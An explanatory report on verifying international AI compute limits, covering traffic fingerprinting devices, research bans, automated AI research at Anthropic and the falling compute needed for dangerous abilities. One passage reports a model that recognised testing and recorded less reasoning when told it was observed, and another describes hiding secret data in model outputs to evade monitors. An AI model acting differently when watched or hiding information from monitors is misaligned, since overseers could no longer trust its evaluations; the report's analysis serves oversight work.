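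The results apply to inference. Training adds calculations and coordinates many more chips, and the experiments do not show that monitors could repeat it exactly. The results are still relevant to a training limit because an owner who wants to hide training is likely to declare it as inference. Such a false declaration is harder to make if monitors can check a sample of the declared inference exactly.

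### Recording a cluster's traffic

Monitors can check inference by re-running it only if they know its inputs and outputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. It would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the monitors, while the owner stored the data. The monitors could later pick some hashes and require the owner to supply the matching data to a secure facility for re-running. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

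Rival states would not have to trust the same processor. Simple optical splitters would send each side a copy of the light in the cable, so both could confirm what the device had done. The device would also overwrite parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers that both sides helped generate. It would send data out on a fixed schedule so that the timing carried no information.

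Nobody has built the device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A single connection at the edge of a data centre commonly carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialised equipment to reach that speed, and estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A larger problem is that a model's answers can carry secrets. If re-running tolerates small differences, an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the owner controls every answer. Exact re-running would remove most of this channel, so the two projects are complementary.

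The device would make it harder to take a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody carried the model out on a drive or sent it by radio. An owner could still use the model inside the cluster and send out only short answers, which could be valuable.

### Where a run begins and ends

Even with perfect records, a developer could divide a long run into several short ones, each starting where the previous one stopped. Shavit proposes requiring every run to begin from random numbers that a known program generates from a short starting value. Monitors could then regenerate the numbers and see whether a "new" run had started from a partly trained model.

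This rule conflicts with post-training, which always starts from an existing model. To add up all of a model's training, monitors would need a chain of transcripts going back to its origin. A model released before the agreement may have no transcript. Monitors could accept the published file as a fixed starting point, but they would then count only the training that came afterwards.

Small amounts of post-training would also be very hard to find. A run at the 10^23 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose needs about eight H100s for a year. At a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine more than 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight. A developer could also use a few chips elsewhere. Shavit accepts that his system could not prevent small-scale adaptation of existing models.

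Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. In ordinary training, a developer can register a hash of the data before the run begins, when it does not yet know what the snapshots will contain. This makes it much harder to invent a matching transcript afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data as it learns, so the developer cannot register a hash of it in advance. Baker and colleagues note that monitors cannot insist on a random order of data either, and would need another way to confirm that the developer had not designed the data to support a false record.

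The size of such a run depends on what the agreement counts. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to update a model and nine times as much to generate attempts for it to learn from. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the run is at half the limit if only the updates count and five times the limit if everything counts. Leaving out the attempts would exempt most of the computation that improved the model, but including them would put identical inference under different rules depending on whether the developer later trained on the text.

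Traffic records could help tell them apart, since answers to customers leave the site while attempts can stay inside. If a company claimed its chips had served customers all month, the records should show a matching amount of outgoing text. But a developer could send the attempts to a second site under an invented customer's name and update the model there. Companies also have legitimate reasons to run models for their own staff.

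Monitors could re-run a sample of attempts exactly to test whether they came from the version of the model that the developer named. Because the model changes throughout the run, the developer would have to save many more versions than in ordinary training. Monitors would also have to sample inference that the rule permits, since they could not otherwise tell how much of it had contributed to training.

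## Can a rule single out dangerous research or uses?

Monitors who sampled inference would still have to judge what each job was for, and under a rule against dangerous research or uses, that judgement would be their main task. Such a rule targets the harm that drafters fear most directly. It could allow ordinary training runs but forbid a small experiment that made dangerous AI cheaper to build. It is also the hardest rule to verify, because the experiment may need only a few people and a few chips, and may look like permitted work even to someone watching it. Negotiators of the chemical and biological weapons conventions faced the same problem when they defined their bans by purpose.

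### Following something other than chips

Baker and colleagues compare six inputs to AI by how specialised each is for large-scale AI and how large its physical footprint is. Inspectors who follow a specialised input see less unrelated work, and inputs with a large footprint are harder to hide.

| Input | Specialised for large-scale AI | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Relatively | Relatively large |
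| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water | No | Varies |

Of compute, algorithms, electricity and people, only compute is both specialised to AI and hard to hide. Algorithms are about as specialised as chips, so a ban on developing them would affect few people outside AI, but they are much easier to hide. Power plants are conspicuous, but they serve all kinds of customers. Experienced researchers fall in between. They can't be copied, but they also do other work, and newcomers can learn their skills.

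These are rough judgements rather than measurements. They do help explain why drafters who want to ban research mostly propose to monitor researchers.

### What a research ban would cover

Scher and colleagues include restrictions on research in their agreement because better algorithms would otherwise let developers keep building more capable models below the compute limits. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sevenfold. They also worry that an approach unlike today's might need very few chips.

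Article VIII of their agreement would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- methods of training on scattered computers that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored sites, and methods designed to get around the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
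- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The restrictions on chip research mainly protect verification, since more efficient chips would make data centres easier to hide.

An international office would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

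*Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It is broader. It would restrict any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that made AI more capable or more efficient, all research on distributed training, and all computer-based approaches to AI beyond machine learning. An inspector applying it to the Covenant-72B project would only have to recognise that the project was developing a way to train over the internet. Scher and colleagues' wording would also require the inspector to decide whether the method could lead to superintelligence outside monitored sites. The broader text is easier to apply but would stop more harmless research.

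Scher and colleagues use a similar shortcut for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, perhaps from a published list. They would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research, so they would not need to predict where it might lead. But developers would have to wait for approval to use harmless improvements, and researchers could still test new ideas in smaller runs.

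A research ban could also be temporary. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier AI research for a couple of years while they prepare for safer development. A short pause would hold back less science than a ban lasting decades, but monitors would find forbidden work just as hard to recognise.

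### Checking what researchers do

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading frontier AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

Suppose one interviewer could see five people a week for 45 weeks a year. Interviewing all 5,000 company researchers once a year would take about 22 interviewers, and interviewing everyone who attends the conferences would take about 310. An agency could manage either, but it could not interview everyone who has the basic knowledge to try something new.

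Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on closely related ones. They would also monitor these researchers' employment, which might reveal that several had left for jobs nobody could identify. Auditors from both countries would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation, and states would offer them and their families asylum. Confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting violations. Credible information could lead to an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision.

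Some details of the agreement would weaken these checks. A researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal a secret government project in front of an official from that government. An inspection would also need the consensus of the agreement's executive council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own site. Both countries would still have their intelligence agencies, which Scher and colleagues treat as a main source of evidence.

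Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Better lie detectors might help interviewers, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

Interviews will often give monitors grounds for suspicion but not proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the people or sites concerned more closely, and in extreme cases demand a temporary shutdown of data centres. A shutdown works better for restricting the use of chips than for restricting research, because monitors can't confirm that a team has stopped working on an idea.

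Scher and colleagues point to precedents from nuclear research. Under a 1946 US law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. From 1994, an international centre helped former Soviet nuclear scientists stay in peaceful work, and a similar programme could help AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a ban. These examples show that governments can restrict research at home and reduce the temptation to evade the rules, but they are weaker evidence that rival states could verify each other's compliance with a research ban.

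### Freedom, vagueness and abuse

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary for a long halt to superintelligence. Someone who wanted only a few years' delay could consistently accept their compute limits and reject their research ban.

The law is also uncertain. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violated freedom of speech. AI research would be harder to keep secret than bomb designs were, because people outside government already have much of the relevant knowledge.

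Vagueness is a more practical problem. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but researchers often can't predict what a result will be useful for. A technique that helps a model learn about proteins from less data might also help a general-purpose model learn language. Scher and colleagues propose that the international office interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and change the rules as the field develops. US nuclear officials already make comparable decisions about what is secret. Consulting the office would help researchers who asked before starting a project, but the office would have broad discretion, and rival governments might dispute its decisions.

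Governments could also misuse powers to track researchers and centralise computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that an unrestricted race is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without an agreement. Otherwise, people would be put under surveillance without avoiding a greater danger.

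### Research by AI systems

Interviews and employment records cover only what people do, but AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. They use inference to write training code or analyse experiments, just as they do to answer customers. Scher and colleagues consider this use of inference much harder to monitor than the creation of a new model. In August 2025, they thought the problem was still manageable because existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the development of superintelligence.

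More recent evidence makes that harder to rely on. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with high uncertainty. Staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it rarely worked entirely on its own.

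In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading US AI companies signed an open letter calling for an international effort to develop the tools to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to slow it deliberately. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, discuss the letter in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They are unsure whether slowing this research would do more good than harm, but they want the government to prepare.

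Their approach is more targeted than a ban. Governments would specify thresholds at which automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. If research crossed one, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues add in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any measure should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. It should also be worth having even if automated research turned out to be harmless, and should avoid creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. Scher and colleagues' research office would be hard to reconcile with that last condition.

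The main disagreement is about how much warning people will have. Scher and colleagues do not expect reliable warning, so they want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Fist and Khan would accept more progress in return for its benefits, so their plan depends on someone noticing in time to respond that research has crossed a threshold.

Moving resources between safety and capability research would also be hard to check, because the same staff and chips can work on both and one project can serve both aims. A technique that makes an AI research assistant follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful for building the next model. Monitors would need a company's internal records and would have to judge its research as well as count its chips.

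### Measuring automated research

A threshold has to refer to something measurable, and the available measures differ widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity does not translate directly into faster company-wide progress. Anthropic's benchmark scores, by contrast, had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

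If the rule set its threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, even investigators with unusual access could not say whether Anthropic had crossed it, because that figure lies well inside METR's interval. Verifiers of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests also struggled to tell whether a test had exceeded it, but they agreed on how to define a kiloton.

The result also depends on which models the company includes. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A company trying to stay under a threshold could therefore benefit from leaving its best model out of the figures. METR warned that the benchmarks might exaggerate real progress because they cover tasks that are easy to check.

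Most measures of AI-led research come from the laboratories themselves. METR reached its own conclusions, but it used data that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report. Infobae says that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. This is a severe form of the transparency-security tradeoff, because the evidence that would prove how fast research is moving could speed up research elsewhere.

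Companies and outside experts may also disagree about the same evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own assessment.

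Fist and colleagues would begin by having companies publicly disclose more about how well AI performs specific research tasks and how much of their own research they have automated. They would leave these disclosures voluntary, and require by law only information about matters such as risk management and incidents.

They also describe two bills before the US Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the government confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that had shown they could materially accelerate AI research without prompting. Such reports would warn officials earlier, but officials would still need a way to check them.

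A government could require those checks at home without first persuading a rival to accept them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that US limits on compute or automated research would shrink the country's lead over China but probably not eliminate it, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. If so, the United States could start with a domestic limit, though the argument is less useful to anyone who wants to stop dangerous research everywhere.

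### Rules on abilities and uses

A government could instead regulate what finished models can do or how people use them. Examples from Baker and colleagues include testing every frontier model for risks to international security, filtering certain requests, and halting the deployment of a model whose risks nobody can manage. Monitors would first have to confirm which model was in use, and their tests would have to measure the right thing.

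Tests are becoming harder to trust. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Good behaviour in such a test may not show how the model would behave in ordinary use. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

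Inspectors could not rely on the public version of a model either. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would learn nothing about private uses, such as a state's cyberattacks, from a website or programming interface. A dishonest operator might also recognise the inspectors' questions and answer them with a safer model.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) rates how close twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference at major commercial providers are to deployment. Fifteen are rated "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already uses technology on which the mechanism could run. The other five are rated lower, on a scale that goes from near-term mechanisms, about two to three years away, to those that need roughly five to ten years of research, to speculative ideas with no working version. A second rater assessed seven of the twenty, agreed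 on five, and was one step more cautious about the other two.

The high ratings are for the technology and don't show that it would stop a determined cheat. Ansari finds the mechanisms ready only where the provider cooperates and its users have low or medium capability. He judges none of them adequate when a powerful state runs the model. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although controls on the surrounding platform may survive. The mechanisms therefore suit a government supervising its own companies much better than a treaty between rivals.

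Monitoring every request would also intrude far more on ordinary users than monitoring a training run. The smallest dangerous uses could still escape monitoring. Sixteen H100s can run Llama 3 405B, so a group could misuse a model of that size while staying within the cluster limit Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features in chips, or taps on their connections, might eventually let monitors confirm that a model never leaves monitored hardware and that they know about all its uses. That could work for a new model that its developer had kept secure, but not for one that people had already downloaded.

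## How long does a limit work as AI needs less compute?

A model that people have already downloaded can also help them train a new one with less compute, for instance by writing its training data. This is one reason the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. A fixed FLOP limit protects less each year, because dangerous abilities become possible below it. At the same time, developers buy more and faster chips, so more projects cross the limit and the rule becomes broader.

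### More projects above the limit

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, if a threshold were set at the size of one year's largest run, the largest run three years later would be 125 times the threshold. Other developers also increase their training compute after the leaders do. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, the level at which their ban would start.

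The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also coming within reach of more developers, because a training run of that size no longer requires an exceptional budget. About 800 H100s could complete such a run in a year, and they cost about $25 million at 2025 prices. Around 200 of the average AI chips that Nvidia makes in 2026 could do the same. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's stock of AI chips could complete about 20,000 such runs a year as of the end of 2025, and more than 50,000 a year as of the end of 2026, though most of those chips do other work.

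Training runs of 10^25 FLOP do not become harmless just because more developers can do them. The same amount of compute will probably produce a more capable model in 2028 than it did in 2024. A regulator who worries about the burden on ordinary developers would therefore want to raise the threshold, while one who worries about dangerous models would want to lower it.

### How fast the requirement falls

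Researchers call the yearly fall in required compute "algorithmic progress", although better training data contribute to it as well. The most cited estimate is about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who started from a formula for a model's loss:

loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ data^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and its dataset become, and the other letters are constants. They then let the effectiveness of each parameter and each unit of data grow each year, and estimated the rate from 231 language models dating from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that developers could match an earlier model's performance with half the compute after about 8.4 months, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3.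 The compute requirement therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pre-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured abilities instead of loss. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and related it to training compute:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

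Here k is the improvement that extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for the same score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. k is the weak point because it could be estimated only from twelve of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold yearly fall, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold one. The full range for the yearly factor is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

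The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, studied how quickly others catch up after one developer reaches an ability. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of benchmark scores between 2023 and 2025. This compute requirement fell by a median of sixteenfold a year, or about sixtyfold by a weighted average. Catching up can be faster than reaching an ability first because developers know that the goal is possible and can train on an existing model's answers.

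A critic commenting on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable. In one version of the analysis, the rates for individual scores ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year. Developers also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute at inference, which the analysis does not count. Even so, the critic and MIRI's author made similar forecasts for the following year. The critic predicted that the compute needed would fall about thirteenfold on the same benchmarks, but warned that the benchmarks would exaggerate real progress. MIRI's author predicted a twentyfold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

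A newer estimate falls between these figures. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of both earlier studies, gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that every estimate is based on little data.

Estimates of how fast AI's compute needs fall differ partly because they answer different questions. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared improvements in algorithms made training only 7.5 times more efficient over its sample period. Yet the compute needed to reach modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The compute needed for an ability seems to fall fastest after the leading developers have moved past it, so the higher estimates are the relevant ones for a danger that some existing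 model already poses.

### How much time a limit has

A constant yearly rate gives a simple formula for the time in which the requirement falls tenfold:

years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly rate)

The table applies it to a violation that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Time until 1,000 are enough | Time until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute for the same performance | About 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
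| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for the same score, leading models | About 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training compute, one expert's best guess | About 10× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | Training compute to catch up with an existing ability | 16× | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | About 60× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

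Satellites can reliably find undisguised sites only if they hold at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a violation could make it too small for them to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as that compute falls. Monitoring known sites and tracking new chips would hold up better, because monitors deal with each chip individually, but both would cost more as more people became able to break the rule.

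Governments could register chips within this time. Scher and colleagues propose giving states 120 days to declare their clusters and gather them in monitored facilities. Over that period, the compute requirement would fall by about 30% if it drops to a third each year, and by about 60% if it drops to a sixteenth.

More precise verification would take much longer. Scher and Thiergart estimate that even limits on network equipment could take up to two years. After two years, a violation that first needed 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 1,100 if the compute required fell threefold a year, 280 if it fell sixfold and 40 if it fell sixteenfold. Harack and colleagues allow five years for reliable checks on what data centres compute. After five years, the same violation would need about 40 H100-equivalents at the threefold rate and little more than one at the sixfold rate.

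According to *The Closing Window* (2026), compute limits would probably be infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A requirement that starts at 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall to one leading gaming card, or about a third of an H100, in about nine years if it shrank threefold each year, and in less than six if it shrank sixfold.

These projections may be too pessimistic for a world with a limit in force. The estimates come from years when developers were rapidly expanding their compute. They also mostly track abilities that some model already had, and developers cannot copy an ability that no model has reached. Even so, a government that wants its verification tools to enforce today's threshold should not plan on having five years to build them.

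### The dispute over compute thresholds

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used trends like these to argue against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Ansari quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She considered the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and quick to change, partly because a training threshold does not count the extra compute that developers use at inference.

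Another paper Ansari cites, by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists further ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models or expand a trained model.

Two months before Hooker's paper, Heim and Koessler published an argument for using compute as a first filter that partly answers her objection. A filter that misses some dangerous models and catches some harmless ones can still save a regulator from testing every model. This defence depends on the regulator doing the tests and adjusting the filter.

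Training compute can rank individual models in the wrong order, but it still identifies the leading developers fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a much higher capability score, by about as much as leading models typically gain in a year. At the frontier, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes advances mainly to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over its sample.

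In 2026 Ansari still found thresholds useful for an initial selection of models, but noted that no existing threshold rule attaches a duty to inference. Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest against a threshold that nobody updates and against treating models below it as safe.

### Who could change the number

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that does not need full approval by the European Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to have similar powers under a pause agreement. They would use capability test results to decide where to set the compute threshold, but not to trigger a pause, because no test covers every risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends thresholds that governments can easily update.

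Rival states would find it harder to hand over this power. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, even an emergency change would lapse after 30 days if the United States or China vetoed it. Either country could therefore keep an outdated threshold in place. States without a seat on the council would have to accept whatever the two agreed.

A state might object to lowering the limit because its companies had already bought chips for runs that would now be forbidden. A state that was behind in AI could complain that a lower limit would preserve the leader's advantage, because the leader would keep the models it had already trained. To prove that a smaller run had become dangerous, the technical body might also have to reveal the method that made it so, which the state that discovered the method might prefer to keep secret.

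An **automatic schedule** would lower the limit unless both parties voted to stop it, so neither could veto a reduction alone. If the limit fell threefold each year, for example, it would drop from 10^25 FLOP to 10^24 in about two years. But the parties would have to choose the rate in advance. If the compute that AI needs actually fell tenfold each year, it would fall 1,000-fold in three years while the limit fell only 27-fold, leaving the limit about 37 times too high. If it fell more slowly than the limit, the schedule would ban harmless work for no benefit. After about six years the limit would also reach 10^22 FLOP, which is within reach of a single H100, and monitors would have little chance of enforcing it.

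**Wider coverage from the start** needs no later vote, and Scher and colleagues' ban includes a small margin of this kind. Each tenfold margin lasts about two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, the figure they use, but only ten months at MIRI's later median. Under their ban, inspectors would also monitor smaller runs and see whether small models were becoming more capable. The drawback of a wide margin is that it stops harmless training immediately to prevent dangerous training later.

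A compute cap has a similar weakness. Monitors could keep counting chips in the same way, but the permitted chips would be able to complete more dangerous runs each year.

**Limits on research** are the only one of these remedies meant to slow the decline in the compute AI needs. If they slowed it from tenfold to twofold a year, a tenfold margin would last more than three years instead of one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to future work to determine how much a research ban would slow the decline.

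How long a limit works depends partly on whether efficiency gains grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that roughly a decade of improvements made large training runs about 3,360 times more efficient, but may have made runs of 10^16 FLOP only 20 times more efficient. Most of the gain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with scale. If this pattern holds, a limit on training would itself slow progress, because developers could no longer get more out of such methods by building larger models. The evidence is weak, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolated from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

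Ho thinks that better data also explain much of the progress, and developers can improve their data without larger training runs. Scher and colleagues include data selection and generation among the methods their agreement covers. This makes their research limits more likely to slow the decline, but it also brings ordinary work on datasets under the rule.
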